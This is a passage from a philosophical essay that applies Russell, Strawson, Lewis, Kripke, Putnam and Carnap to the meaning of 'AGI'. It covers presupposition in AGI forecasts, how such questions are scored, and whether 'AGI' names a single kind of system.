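In symbols, this is ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → x = y) ∧ Cx), where *F* means "is a first AGI system" and *C* means "will be built in China". If nobody ever builds an AGI system, the prediction is false because there is no first one. It is also false if two laboratories finish at the same moment, even if both are in China.

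Russell had to explain what happens when someone denies such a sentence. His example was "The present King of France is bald". Either this sentence or its denial should be true. But France had no king, so a list of all the bald things would not include him, and neither would a list of all the things that aren't bald.

Russell's own solution was that the denial has two meanings. "The first AGI system will not be built in China" can mean that there will be a first AGI system and it will be built elsewhere, which is false if nobody builds one. It can also mean that the original prediction is wrong, for whatever reason, which is true if nobody builds one. Russell said that a description has a "primary" occurrence when its claim of existence applies to the whole sentence, as in the first meaning, and a "secondary" occurrence when that claim is part of what the speaker denies, as in the second.

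Russell applied the same analysis to the argument that a most perfect being must exist because existence is a perfection. Spelled out, the argument begins with the premise that there is exactly one most perfect being, and he objected that nobody has proved this. It would be the same mistake to argue that the most capable possible AI system must exist because a system that exists can do more than one that doesn't.

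Russell also considered definitions that contain the word "the", such as "*m* − *n* is the number which, added to *n*, gives *m*". He read this as an instruction for rewriting any sentence in which "*m* − *n*" appears. If there is no such number, the instruction still works, but every sentence in which the phrase has a primary occurrence is false. He preferred this to the logician Gottlob Frege's proposal to supply an object by convention, so that "the King of France" would stand for the empty class, which he found "plainly artificial". The date in 9999 is open to the same complaint. On Russell's account, a government report can define "the AGI date" as "the date on which an AGI system first operates" without proving that there is such a date. But any forecast it makes about the AGI date includes the claim that there will be one.

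Peter Strawson rejected Russell's analysis in his 1950 article "On Referring", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he always defended the article's central claim. Cohen's *Strawson* (2008) explains that, for Strawson, a speaker who uses such a sentence identifies something and says something about it. If there is nothing to identify, she cannot say anything about it, so her utterance is neither true nor false. The sentence still has a meaning, because people could use it on another occasion to make a true or false statement.

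According to Russell, someone who says "The king of France is bald" is stating, in part, that there is a king of France. Strawson holds that she presupposes this instead, and that her statement can be true or false only if there is a king.

Cohen's main objection is that Strawson's account leaves some meaningful sentences without a truth value. He thinks this is most plausible for sentences with words such as "this" and "she", whose reference depends on the context. Somebody who points at an empty room and says "She is on fire" has broken a rule for using "she". Descriptions often don't depend on context like this. Russell complained that Strawson had focused on the word "present" in "the present king of France", and that Strawson's argument would have failed if the example had been "the king of France in 1905". Likewise, a prediction about the first AGI system to operate before 2100 is about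 the same period whenever somebody makes it.

People's reactions to such sentences also vary. Many hesitate to call "The king of France is bald" true or false, but readily call "The king of France visited New Zealand yesterday" false. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* broadly accepts the explanation that people reject some of these sentences as false because the sentences are also wrong about something independent of the missing king. For example, someone could check a list of yesterday's visitors to New Zealand and see that no king of France was on it, without knowing whether France has a king.

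The prediction about China seems closer to the New Zealand example. An investigator could examine every AI system built in China, find that none is an AGI system, and call the prediction false without looking at any other country. There is no similar set of systems to check for "The first AGI system will be kind", so people may be more inclined to call it neither true nor false.

*Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* quotes and defends Russell's remark that the choice of what to call "false" is "purely a verbal question". This may be right for philosophers, who can agree on all the facts and still use the word differently, but if two people have bet on the prediction, somebody has to decide whether one of them has lost.

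### Scoring a forecast as "no" or annulling it

If people bet on the forecast "The first AGI system will be built in China" and nobody builds one, a judge who follows Russell resolves the bet as "no", while one who follows Strawson annuls it and returns the stakes. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus can also annul a question. Either way, the bet needs a deadline, since nobody can wait long enough to observe that something never happens.

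The choice changes what a forecaster should answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build an AGI system by 2100 and, if so, a 30% chance that the first will be in China. If "no AGI system" counts as "no", her probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

Under annulment, the cases without AGI don't affect the forecast. A ticket might cost *p* dollars, pay one dollar if the first AGI system is built in China, and be refunded if there is no AGI system by the deadline. Her expected gain would be 0.6 × (0.3 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0.30. A fair price is therefore 30 cents, and her forecast should be 30%.

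| Question, with a deadline of 2100 | No AGI system counts as "no" | No AGI system leads to annulment |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first AGI system be built in China? | 18% | 30% |
| Will the first AGI system be built outside China? | 42% | 70% |
| Total | 60% | 100% |

Her 18% leaves a probability of 82% for "no", of which 42 points are for another country building AGI first and 40 points are for no AGI at all. These correspond to Russell's two ways of denying the prediction. A reader who sees only the 18% could easily misread it as a sign that she thinks China is far behind. A second forecaster who thinks AGI has only a 20% chance, but is 90% sure that China would be first if it were built, would also answer 18%, although he disagrees with her about both how likely AGI is and who would build it first.

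Annulment isolates the forecasters' views on China, at 30% and 90%, but hides their views on AGI. The last column doesn't show that the first forecaster gives a 40% chance of there being no AGI. A question writer who wants to know both has to ask separately whether anyone will build an AGI system by the deadline.

### What remains after "not"

Linguists can test for presuppositions without choosing between Russell and Strawson, by negating a sentence and checking which implications remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) uses the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies that there is a knave, that somebody stole the tarts, and that the knave did something illegal. Someone who says "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" no longer implies that the knave did something illegal, but still seems to presuppose that there is a knave and that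 somebody stole the tarts.

Negation is awkward to apply to some sentences, so the encyclopedia recommends trying other changes as well. The prediction about China gives the same result under all of these:

- The first AGI system won't be built in China.
- Will the first AGI system be built in China?
- Perhaps the first AGI system will be built in China.
- If the first AGI system is built in China, other governments will be alarmed.

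Each of them suggests that there will be a first AGI system. None implies that China will have it, although the original did.

The result changes if the speaker replaces "the first" with "an". Someone who says "An AGI system will be built in China" claims that there will be one, but someone who denies this by saying "No AGI system will be built in China" doesn't suggest that anyone will build one anywhere. The first speaker states the claim explicitly, so a listener can dispute it with a simple "no".

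Many other expressions carry presuppositions. "The company knows that its model is an AGI system" presupposes that the model is one. Replacing "knows" with "believes" removes that presupposition. Clauses with "before" usually have the same effect as "knows", so "Parliament should act before AGI arrives" sounds as though AGI will arrive. But "The novelist died before she finished her book" doesn't imply that she finished it.

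Speakers can also cancel a presupposition, though more easily in a denial, a question or a conditional than in a plain statement. "The first AGI system won't be built in China, because nobody will ever build one" makes sense, but only on the second of Russell's readings. Nobody can sensibly say "The first AGI system will be built in China, but nobody will ever build one."

Putting the assumption in an "if" clause also avoids presupposing it. "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" doesn't presuppose a knave, and "If anyone builds an AGI system by 2100, the first will be built in China" doesn't presuppose AGI. But this wording doesn't settle how to score the question if nobody builds one. Under the encyclopedia's strong Kleene rules, a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. The first forecaster would then have to answer 58%, adding her 18% for China to her 40%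 for no AGI. Under the weak Kleene rules, a conditional has no truth value if either part lacks one, which would suggest annulling the question and forecasting 30%. The same beliefs can therefore justify 18%, 30% or 58%, depending on how somebody scores the question if there is no AGI.

### Whether "never" answers "when"

A question can also take something for granted, and one way to find out what is to ask what must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Will AGI arrive by 2040?" has a true answer whatever happens, provided people agree on a definition. The answer is "no" if AGI arrives in 2041 or never arrives. "Will AGI arrive before 2040 or later?" has a true answer only if AGI arrives at some point, because AGI arrives in both of the possibilities it offers.

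"When will AGI arrive?" is harder to classify because what it presupposes depends on whether "never" counts as an answer. If only dates count, the question has a true answer only if AGI arrives, so it takes arrival for granted. If "never" also counts, the question has a true answer either way and leaves arrival open.

The way people object to presuppositions is some evidence that "never" is an ordinary answer to the question of when AGI will arrive. A Stanford University course handout by the linguist Christopher Potts uses the sentence "Sam quit smoking." Someone who replies "No, he didn't" still seems to accept that Sam used to smoke. To dispute that, people usually have to interrupt the conversation with something like "Just a second: Sam never smoked!" A sceptic about AGI can interrupt with "Wait a minute, who says it will arrive?", but she can also reply "Never" without interrupting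 the conversation.

But an easy reply can still reject an assumption. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, somebody asks whether it was the knave that stole the tarts and is told, "Certainly not: there is no knave here." This answers the question and also rejects its assumption that there is a knave. "Never" may likewise answer a "when" question while rejecting its assumption that there is a correct date.

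In conversation, it makes little difference whether "never" answers the question "When will AGI arrive?" or rejects it, because the questioner understands the reply either way. The distinction matters when a survey form accepts only a year. The wording "When, if ever, will AGI arrive?" makes "never" clearly an answer.

Some questions can't easily be answered by people who doubt that AGI will arrive. Answering "never" to "How long after AGI arrives will superintelligence follow?" would mean that AGI arrives and superintelligence doesn't, so someone who thinks AGI will never arrive needs a whole sentence to say so. A request for the year by which AGI is 50% likely raises a similar problem. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will never arrive can give a probability for every year, but none of them will reach 50%.

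### Seeking, fearing and prohibiting

OpenAI can try to build AGI even if AGI never exists, but it can't sell AGI unless AGI exists. Similarly, people can seek, fear, prohibit or prepare for something that doesn't exist, but they can't test or own it.

Russell's distinction between primary and secondary occurrences explains part of this. In his example, King George IV wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, a novel published anonymously. Normally this means that he wished to know whether exactly one man wrote *Waverley* and Scott was that man, so he was partly wondering whether the book had a single author. But if he had seen the author in the distance and asked "Is that Scott?", he would have been wondering about an actual man. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto* and the second *de re*.

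"The laboratory is seeking an AGI system" has the same two readings. Usually it means that the laboratory is trying to build or acquire one, which leaves open whether one exists. It could also mean that a particular AGI system already exists, perhaps in a rival's data centre, and that the laboratory is trying to get hold of it.

Similarly, people who fear superintelligence generally fear that somebody will build a superintelligent system. They presumably assume that something could fit that description, but their fear is not evidence that they are right.

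A ban on superintelligence does not assume that superintelligence exists. It forbids anyone to build a system that fits a certain description, and if everyone obeys, nothing ever will fit it. The law needs only that description, not a name for an existing thing, so the absence of any superintelligence would not make the ban confused. If a legislature passes such a ban, it is reasonable to guess that it thinks somebody could build such a system, since a ban on perpetual motion machines would be pointless, but the ban does not logically imply this. The description does have to be clear enough for officials to tell whether a given machine breaks the law.

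"The government should prepare for AGI" doesn't assume that AGI will arrive, just as a town can prepare for a flood that never comes. It does suggest that AGI is likely enough to justify preparing. Other wording can imply that AGI will arrive. "The government isn't preparing for the arrival of AGI", for example, sounds like a complaint about something that is coming. A writer who wants to avoid this can write that the government should prepare for the possibility that somebody builds AGI.

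Verbs like "think" and "believe" can also make it unclear whose assumption a sentence expresses. If a journalist writes that a minister thinks the first AGI system will be built in China, the minister presumably expects AGI to be built, but the journalist may not.

### How listeners come to accept an assumption

A presupposition can enter a conversation even if nobody accepted it beforehand. David Lewis called this accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If a remark requires a presupposition and nobody objects, the presupposition "straightway" comes into existence and the remark becomes acceptable. This is why it is odd to say, out of the blue, "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children." Listeners already take it for granted that Fred has children by the time they hear the second half. The sentence is fine in the opposite order.

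Lewis compared the assumptions in force at a given point in a conversation to the score in a baseball game. The big difference is that a speaker can often add an assumption by talking as if it had already been agreed. In baseball, a batter may walk to first base after four balls (pitches outside the area where he is expected to hit them), and setting off after three doesn't make it four.

Suppose a television presenter asks a panel what lawyers will do after the first AGI system arrives. One guest says they will retrain, and another says they will retire. Neither the guests nor the presenter has claimed that an AGI system will arrive. Yet if a third guest added "and there will be an AGI system", that guest would sound as odd as the speaker who mentions Fred's children too late, because the panel now treats arrival as settled without having discussed it. To prevent this, a guest would have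 had to object when the presenter asked the question.

Accommodation doesn't mean the panel believes AGI will arrive. Lewis notes that people may take something for granted sincerely or only "for the sake of the argument", and he says his rule holds only within certain limits. The MIT lecture notes *Lewis* point to one such limit by asking whether people who readily fill a gap with a new assumption would also give up a belief they already hold. If they wouldn't, the presenter's question is more likely to influence viewers who have never thought about AGI than those who have decided it is impossible.

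Accommodation can change what a panel's members take for granted, but it cannot make a prediction about AI true. Lewis also describes a master who can make something permissible for a slave just by saying that it is permitted. Nobody has that kind of authority over whether engineers will succeed in building an AGI system.

Lewis's rule also depends on listeners having a chance to object. A person filling in a questionnaire can't interrupt it, so her silence is weaker evidence of agreement than a panel guest's. If she answers "When will AGI arrive?" with 2060, she may expect AGI in 2060, or she may only be supposing for the sake of argument that it will arrive at some point.

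Researchers could measure how much the wording influences people by asking half of a group when AGI will arrive and the other half whether it will, then asking everyone how likely it is ever to arrive. If those asked "when" gave higher probabilities, the wording would have changed their beliefs and not just what they accept for the sake of conversation. Lewis's rule makes this effect plausible, but only an experiment could show whether it happens and how large it is.

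## How a word can refer to something not yet built

People can discuss AGI without having seen an AGI system. Philosophers have two main accounts of what connects a word to the things it stands for. On the descriptive account, speakers associate a word with a description, and the word applies to whatever fits that description. On the causal account, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, someone attaches a word to actual things, and other people learn the word from that person. People can therefore define AGI by description before the first AGI system exists, but they would need an actual system to define it by sample.

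### Descriptions and samples

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter fits the descriptive account, because it covers any system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, whoever builds it. If nobody ever builds one, "AGI" will still have a meaning, even though it applies to nothing.

Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name usually doesn't refer to whoever fits the description people associate with it. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt really found the proof and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Schmidt would fit the description, but people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, because they learned the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

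Kripke extended this account to words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger". He imagined someone introducing "gold" as the name of the substance that almost all of a set of samples are made of, since a few might be fool's gold. Chemists could then discover that gold is the element with atomic number 79. They could also find that some gold is white, or that something with every familiar sign of gold isn't gold.

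Putnam (1973) made a similar argument with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, whose seas contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Visitors from Earth would suppose that "water" means the same in both places until they analysed the liquid. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam adds that the word already differed in meaning on the two planets in 1750, when no chemist could have told the liquids apart. He also points out that someone who defines water by pointing to a glass makes the empirical assumption that the glass contains the same liquid as other samples of water. A definition by sample therefore assumes that something fits the word now, which is the strongest of the four existence assumptions.

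People introduced "AGI" by describing it, not by pointing to an agreed example. Someone who knows the term only from the news can still use it, much as Kripke says that a person who knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" can talk about Feynman. Both words reach such speakers through a chain of earlier speakers. The chain for Feynman's name goes back to the man himself, but the chains for "AGI" go back to different descriptions.

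In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) defends the descriptive account by allowing descriptions to mention these chains. Someone who can't tell a beech from an elm may think of beeches as the trees that people's use of "beech tree" traces back to. A newspaper reader might similarly understand AGI as whatever AI researchers mean by "AGI". This helps only if the researchers can explain it some other way. Kripke warned about circular descriptions, as when people know Einstein only as the discoverer of relativity, and relativity only as Einstein's theory. Explaining AGI as what AI companies are trying to build, and AI companies as those trying to build AGI, is circular in the same way.

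### Neptune and Vulcan

Kripke accepted that a description can sometimes introduce a name, and gave Neptune as an example. Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was disturbing it. If he named the planet before anyone had seen it, he could only have picked it out as the planet causing those irregularities. Astronomers found it in 1846.

Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also had an unexplained irregularity, and postulated the planet Vulcan. *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong* credits the idea of such a planet to Jacques Babinet, in 1846. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

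Before the searches, astronomers understood "Vulcan" as well as they understood "Neptune", and they could not have worked out from the words that they would find Neptune but not Vulcan. Likewise, we can't work out from a definition of "AGI" whether AGI will ever be built.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Neptune already existed when Le Verrier predicted it, while an AGI system will exist only if people make one. A closer example is the philosopher David Kaplan's "Newman-1", a name for the first child born in the twenty-second century. Someone can already say which child the name is for, although the child's parents may not have been born yet.

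A description can also pick something out without giving the meaning of its name. Le Verrier could have believed that Neptune would never have disturbed Uranus if something had knocked it off course a million years earlier. The planet would still have been Neptune, even though it would not have fit the description used to pick it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can introduce common nouns in this way too.

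Suppose somebody introduces "AGI" with the description "the kind of system that first outperforms people at most paid work", and the first such system uses a design called D. Another laboratory later gets equally good results with a completely different design, E. If the description only served to pick out a kind, "AGI" refers to systems with design D, and the E system isn't AGI, just as the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water. A small D system that couldn't do paid work would still be AGI. If the description gives the meaning, both laboratories have built AGI and the small system doesn't count. OpenAI's "by which we mean" suggests that its description gives the meaning. This reading also suits most of the reasons people have for using the word. For example, a government worried about unemployment has no reason to care which design a machine uses.

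### Whether people could be the sample

Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition on humans, the only example of general intelligence they recognise. Someone could try to turn this into a definition by sample, in which general intelligence is the ability that almost all the people in a sample share, and AGI is an artificial system with the same ability. This definition would assume that people have general intelligence, but not that any machine does.

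It is hard to say what "the same ability" means. Chemists could settle the equivalent question for gold by finding the element, but for intelligence there are at least three candidates for what the people in the sample share.

| What the people share | What a machine would need | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A type of brain tissue | The same tissue | No computer could have general intelligence, however well it performed |
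| A way of processing information | The same way of processing it | A machine that got the same results by another method would be like fool's gold |
| A level of performance | The same performance | The sample only sets a standard, and the definition is again a description |

A definition based on brain tissue would exclude almost everything that AI companies are trying to build. A definition based on information processing would make AGI something for scientists to discover, and tests of ability would only be evidence of it. Hendrycks and colleagues use human performance as the standard, so a machine can get a full score without working like a brain.

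The sample might also contain more than one kind of thing, or none worth naming. Kripke thought that if the original pieces of gold had turned out to consist of two substances, people might have said that there were two kinds of gold, or stopped using the word. Gopnik, who denies that there is any general intelligence, would presumably say that the human sample fails in this way.

People who believe that current chatbots are already AGI could use the chatbots as their sample instead, but the name might still fail to pick out a new kind of system. In another of Kripke's cases, scientists find some items and believe that they belong to a new kind, because the items seem to have a characteristic that rules out every known kind. Later the scientists discover that their observations were mistaken and that the items belong to a familiar kind. Kripke says that the new kind doesn't exist, even though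 the items are real and all alike. Similarly, if people named AGI after certain chatbots because faulty tests made the chatbots look completely different from earlier software, the chatbots would exist but AGI, as a new kind of system, would not.

### What the makers intend

AI systems are artefacts, unlike gold and tigers, whose natures don't depend on what people think about them. On one view, what kind of artefact something is depends partly on what its maker meant it to be. A carpenter's table is therefore a table even if nobody ever uses it. Hikers who eat lunch on a flat boulder don't make it a table, because nobody built it to be one. The maker also has to succeed well enough, so a pile of planks that collapses at once isn't a table, even if the carpenter meant it to be.

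Putnam thought that even artefact words could behave like "water". He held that if the things people on Twin Earth write with turned out to be organisms that look exactly like pencils, there would be no pencils on Twin Earth. Someone who thinks makers' intentions matter could agree, on the grounds that nobody made the organisms as pencils.

The intention view helps explain how a word for an artefact can exist before any sample does. A carpenter needs some idea of a table before making one, and an engineer who means to build AGI needs some idea of what would count as AGI. That idea has to come from a description, at least until there is an AGI system to copy.

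But "AGI" probably doesn't require a particular intention. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers' complaints and finds that it can do most paid work better than people can. The model is AGI under the definition in OpenAI's charter, although nobody meant to build AGI. If the word required that intention, the company could truthfully deny having built AGI, even though its rivals would face the same competitor. Intending to build AGI isn't enough either, since not every laboratory that has tried has succeeded.

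### Splitting a theory in two

When a theory introduces a new word, people may have to learn its meaning from the theory alone. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, compares this to a detective's announcement that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. His listeners have never heard these names and learn them from the parts X, Y and Z play in his story. If they find that Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and no other three people, did what he describes, they have to conclude that these are X, Y and Z.

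The detective could have started with "There are three people such that ..." and left out the names, and he would have explained the murder just as well. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed rewriting scientific theories in this way. Let T(AGI) be a theory about AGI. Its Ramsey sentence replaces the new word with a variable:

∃x T(x)

This means that something does what the theory describes. It is the factual part of the theory, and people can discuss it without the word "AGI". Carnap paired it with a conditional, now known as the Carnap sentence:

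∃x T(x) → T(AGI)

The word "AGI" gets its meaning from the claim that if anything does what the theory describes, AGI does. Carnap had struggled to find a way to tell which sentences containing theoretical words are true because of their meaning. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* quotes his admission that for a while he feared he would have to settle for an "almost trivial" condition, under which some of these sentences would count as true by meaning only if they were truths of logic.

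*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) explains that the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence together are logically equivalent to the original theory. The Ramsey sentence implies everything the theory implies in the old vocabulary. The Carnap sentence implies nothing in that vocabulary except truths of logic, so it passes the conservativeness test for definitions. If something satisfies the theory, letting "AGI" stand for that thing makes the Carnap sentence true. If nothing does, the Carnap sentence is still true, because it is a conditional whose "if" clause is false. The Ramsey sentence thus corresponds to Mill's postulate, and the Carnap sentence to his definition proper.

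Take a theory with two clauses. Let *x* range over kinds of AI system, including possible designs that nobody has built.

- A(AGI): systems of this kind can learn any office job as well as a person can.
- B(AGI): some laboratory will build a system of this kind by 2050.

| Part of the theory | Formula | Meaning | Can a sceptic accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | ∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)) | There is a kind of AI system that can learn any office job as well as a person can, and some laboratory will build one by 2050 | No |
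| Meaning-giving | ∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)) → (A(AGI) ∧ B(AGI)) | If there is such a kind, AGI is such a kind | Yes |

The sceptic may still think such a system is possible, and so accept ∃x A(x) and deny only that anyone will build one by 2050. Another sceptic may think no machine could learn every office job, and deny ∃x A(x) as well. Both can accept the Carnap sentence and argue with believers while using the term in the same sense.

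Neither sceptic can yet conclude that there is no such thing as AGI. The Carnap sentence leaves open what "AGI" stands for if nothing satisfies the theory, so as far as it goes the word might stand for a kind of toaster. Lewis therefore adds another rule of meaning:

¬∃x T(x) → ¬∃x (x = AGI)

If nothing satisfies the theory, "AGI" refers to nothing. Under this rule, a sceptic who rejects the factual part can also say there is no such thing as AGI.

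The example also shows why a deadline doesn't belong in a definition. If a laboratory built the first such system in 2051, nothing would satisfy both clauses, and on a strict reading there would be no such thing as AGI. Lewis's way of handling slightly wrong theories suggests using a weaker theory to introduce the word and adding the rest as further hypotheses. Clause A would then define "AGI", and clause B would be a forecast that could turn out false. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and someone who thinks it will never arrive could then use the word in the same sense.

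A similar problem arises when a theory introduces "AGI" and "superintelligence" together. Lewis allows a theory to define several words at once, in which case its factual part has several variables, as in ∃x ∃y T(x, y). Suppose the theory describes AGI as a system that matches people and goes on to design superintelligence. If somebody builds machines that match people but never design anything better, no pair of systems fits the theory, so strictly "AGI" refers to nothing.

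The method also needs words that people already understand, such as "office job" and "person". Lewis warns in *Putnam's Paradox* that if people tried to introduce their whole vocabulary this way, almost any theory would be true in almost any world, because nothing would tie the words to particular things.

### Phlogiston and near fits

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. Burning normally takes up oxygen instead, and no substance does anything close to what the theory described. Lewis therefore sees no alternative to saying that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. The word still has a meaning, and he compares such words to the phrase "the moon of Venus", which people understand although Venus has no moon.

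However, a theory can be false and its central word can still refer to something. Suppose the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when Y really went at 11:37. Nobody fits his story exactly, but "Y" still refers to Peacock. Lewis holds that a new word should refer to whatever comes nearest to satisfying the theory that introduced it, as long as a single thing comes nearest and comes near enough.

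It can be unclear whether something fits a description nearly enough for the term to refer to it. Chemists who believed in phlogiston gave the name "dephlogisticated air" to a gas in which things burned especially well, because they thought it contained no phlogiston. The gas was oxygen, and it did behave as they said, but phlogiston does not exist. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis supposes that there is no definite answer to whether their phrase referred to oxygen or to nothing.

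Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, builds this tolerance into both the factual part of a theory and the part that gives a term its meaning. In his example from physics, the factual part is the claim that some quantity does what the theory of entropy describes, or near enough, and the other part reserves the name "entropy" for that quantity. Applied to AGI, this lets a sceptic reject the exact claim that a machine will learn every office job, but accept that one will come close.

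The ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues can serve as a test if each ability counts as a clause in a theory of AGI. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4, but having the highest score isn't enough for "AGI" to apply to a system. Some AI system always has the highest score, so if that were enough, "AGI" would have applied to something as soon as any AI existed.

The total score doesn't determine what is near enough either. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90%, and so would a system with 90% for every ability. An employer who needs a worker to remember last week's meeting would find the second system much closer to a person, but someone who only wants single questions answered may prefer the first.

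Lewis calls near fits "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". The detective's story is easy to understand because everyone can see that the murder matters more than the time of a trip to the attic. But people don't agree about which clauses matter most in a theory of AGI. Two people could accept every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. More tests wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about how far a system can fall short of the definition and still count.

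### Several equally good fits

A theory may also fit more than one thing. Lewis at first thought that the word it defines would then refer to nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" refers to nothing because Mars has two moons. Any choice between the candidates would be arbitrary, and he thought scientists could reasonably hope for theories that fit only one thing. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he points out that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing. The same applies when someone adds requirements to a definition of AGI.

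Lewis later changed his mind. In *Putnam's Paradox*, he says that a word refers equally to two candidates if both fit perfectly, or if both fit imperfectly but about equally well and nothing fits better. He cites Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics. Einstein's theory has two quantities that each do part of what Newton expected of mass, and neither fits the name clearly better. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says only that it might be better, "sometimes or always", to call such a word ambiguous, and he leans towards treating "the moon of Mars" the same way.

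Suppose a theory describes AGI as a kind of system that outperforms people at most paid work, matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities, and works without supervision. Two laboratories build different systems:

- Clerk outperforms people at most paid work and needs no supervision, but can't remember today what it learned yesterday.
- Scholar matches an educated adult on all ten abilities and needs no supervision, but runs too slowly to compete for most paid work.

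Clerk and Scholar each meet two of the three clauses. If both come close enough to fitting the definition, and equally close, Lewis's 1972 view implies that "AGI" refers to nothing, so AGI doesn't exist. On his 1984 view, the word refers to both, so AGI exists. People could therefore agree about what Clerk and Scholar can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they treat ties differently.

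On the later view, "AGI works without supervision" is true because it holds for every system the word could stand for. "AGI remembers what it learned yesterday" is true of Scholar but false of Clerk, so it isn't definitely true or false until somebody says which kind they mean.

Ties cause less trouble for the general term "AGI system" because it can apply to any number of things. Clerk and Scholar can both be AGI systems if each comes close enough to the definition, just as a bicycle and a lorry can both be vehicles. Problems arise when people treat "AGI" as the name of one kind of system and expect every example to have the same abilities.

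Lewis also suggests that some things are better candidates for what a word refers to, because they reflect real similarities in the world. He gives the example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. People can refer to this object, as he does, but a word is unlikely to stand for it if there is a better candidate. The class of silver things is a better candidate than the class of metal things, which is better than the class of green things.

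This could help decide between Clerk and Scholar. Which systems outperform people at most paid work depends partly on what employers pay for, so a change in the economy could move a system into or out of that class even if the system stayed the same. If the ten abilities depend on a common mechanism, the systems that share it would form a better class to name, and "AGI" would more plausibly refer to Scholar's kind. If the abilities are only a collection of separate skills, Scholar loses that advantage.

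## Whether there is one thing for "AGI" to name

Whether "AGI" refers to Scholar's kind of system depends partly on whether its abilities have a common source. Mill met a similar problem with the word "justice". He thought that people who ask what justice is want to know more than how people use the word, and he divided their inquiry into several questions. Applied to AGI, they are:

- Do people agree about which systems are AGI?
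- Do those systems have a property in common?
- If they do, what is it?
- If they don't, how should people draw up a class for the word to stand for?

People can agree on how to use a name, but whether the things it names share a property is a question of fact. Facts can also guide how we draw up a class, though we still have to decide what belongs in it. Mill's method works best when people already agree on many cases, as they do about just and unjust acts. For AGI, people agree mainly on what doesn't qualify, such as a pocket calculator.

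### Whether people agree on the cases

In 2023 a team of researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) says that critics largely accepted the team's account of what GPT-4 did, but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence.

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as an achievement. The paper then applies them to the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

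| What the family counts | Example | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | A composite of popular claims | Yes, for anyone who accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic effect | OpenAI's charter | Unclear without evidence that AI is replacing workers across the economy |
| Position on a scale | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | No, only "Emerging AGI" |
| A profile of human abilities | The ten-ability score | No, because the profile has large gaps, especially in memory |
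| Efficiency at learning new tasks | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | No, since the best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24% |

Only the performance-based family certified the claim. Aguilera Briones also includes a sixth position, which rejects any single threshold and so gives no verdict.

The claim sounds stronger than it is because it mentions a well-educated adult, the standard Hendrycks and colleagues also use. They require a system to match that adult across all ten abilities, but for the claim to be true, the system only has to outperform the adult on many tasks, which the claimant can choose.

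Aguilera Briones acknowledges having chosen and grouped the definitions, done the scoring and written the claim alone, and calls for independent evaluators to repeat the exercise. The performance-based definition is also the author's own reconstruction, so one family out of five doesn't measure how many experts would say yes. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before systems such as GPT-6 Astra. Still, the comparison shows that disputes like the one over Clerk and Scholar arise about real systems.

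Aguilera Briones expects that better evidence about what AI can do won't end the disagreement by itself, because the definitions reflect different views about which achievements matter. This seems right for systems that satisfy some families of definitions and not others. But if a system satisfied all five, only people who reject any threshold would still object to calling it AGI. So the disagreement about today's systems need not last, even if people never agree on a definition.

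Mill also described how a word can spread from one thing to another by a series of resemblances, until the things it covers have nothing in common. "AGI" could spread this way if people applied it first to a chatbot that talks like a person, then to a program that does a person's job, and then to one that merely earns as much as a large company.

### Whether one ability explains the scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

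The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among test-takers. In people, this sum typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. It accounted for 90% among 19 AI models tested on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

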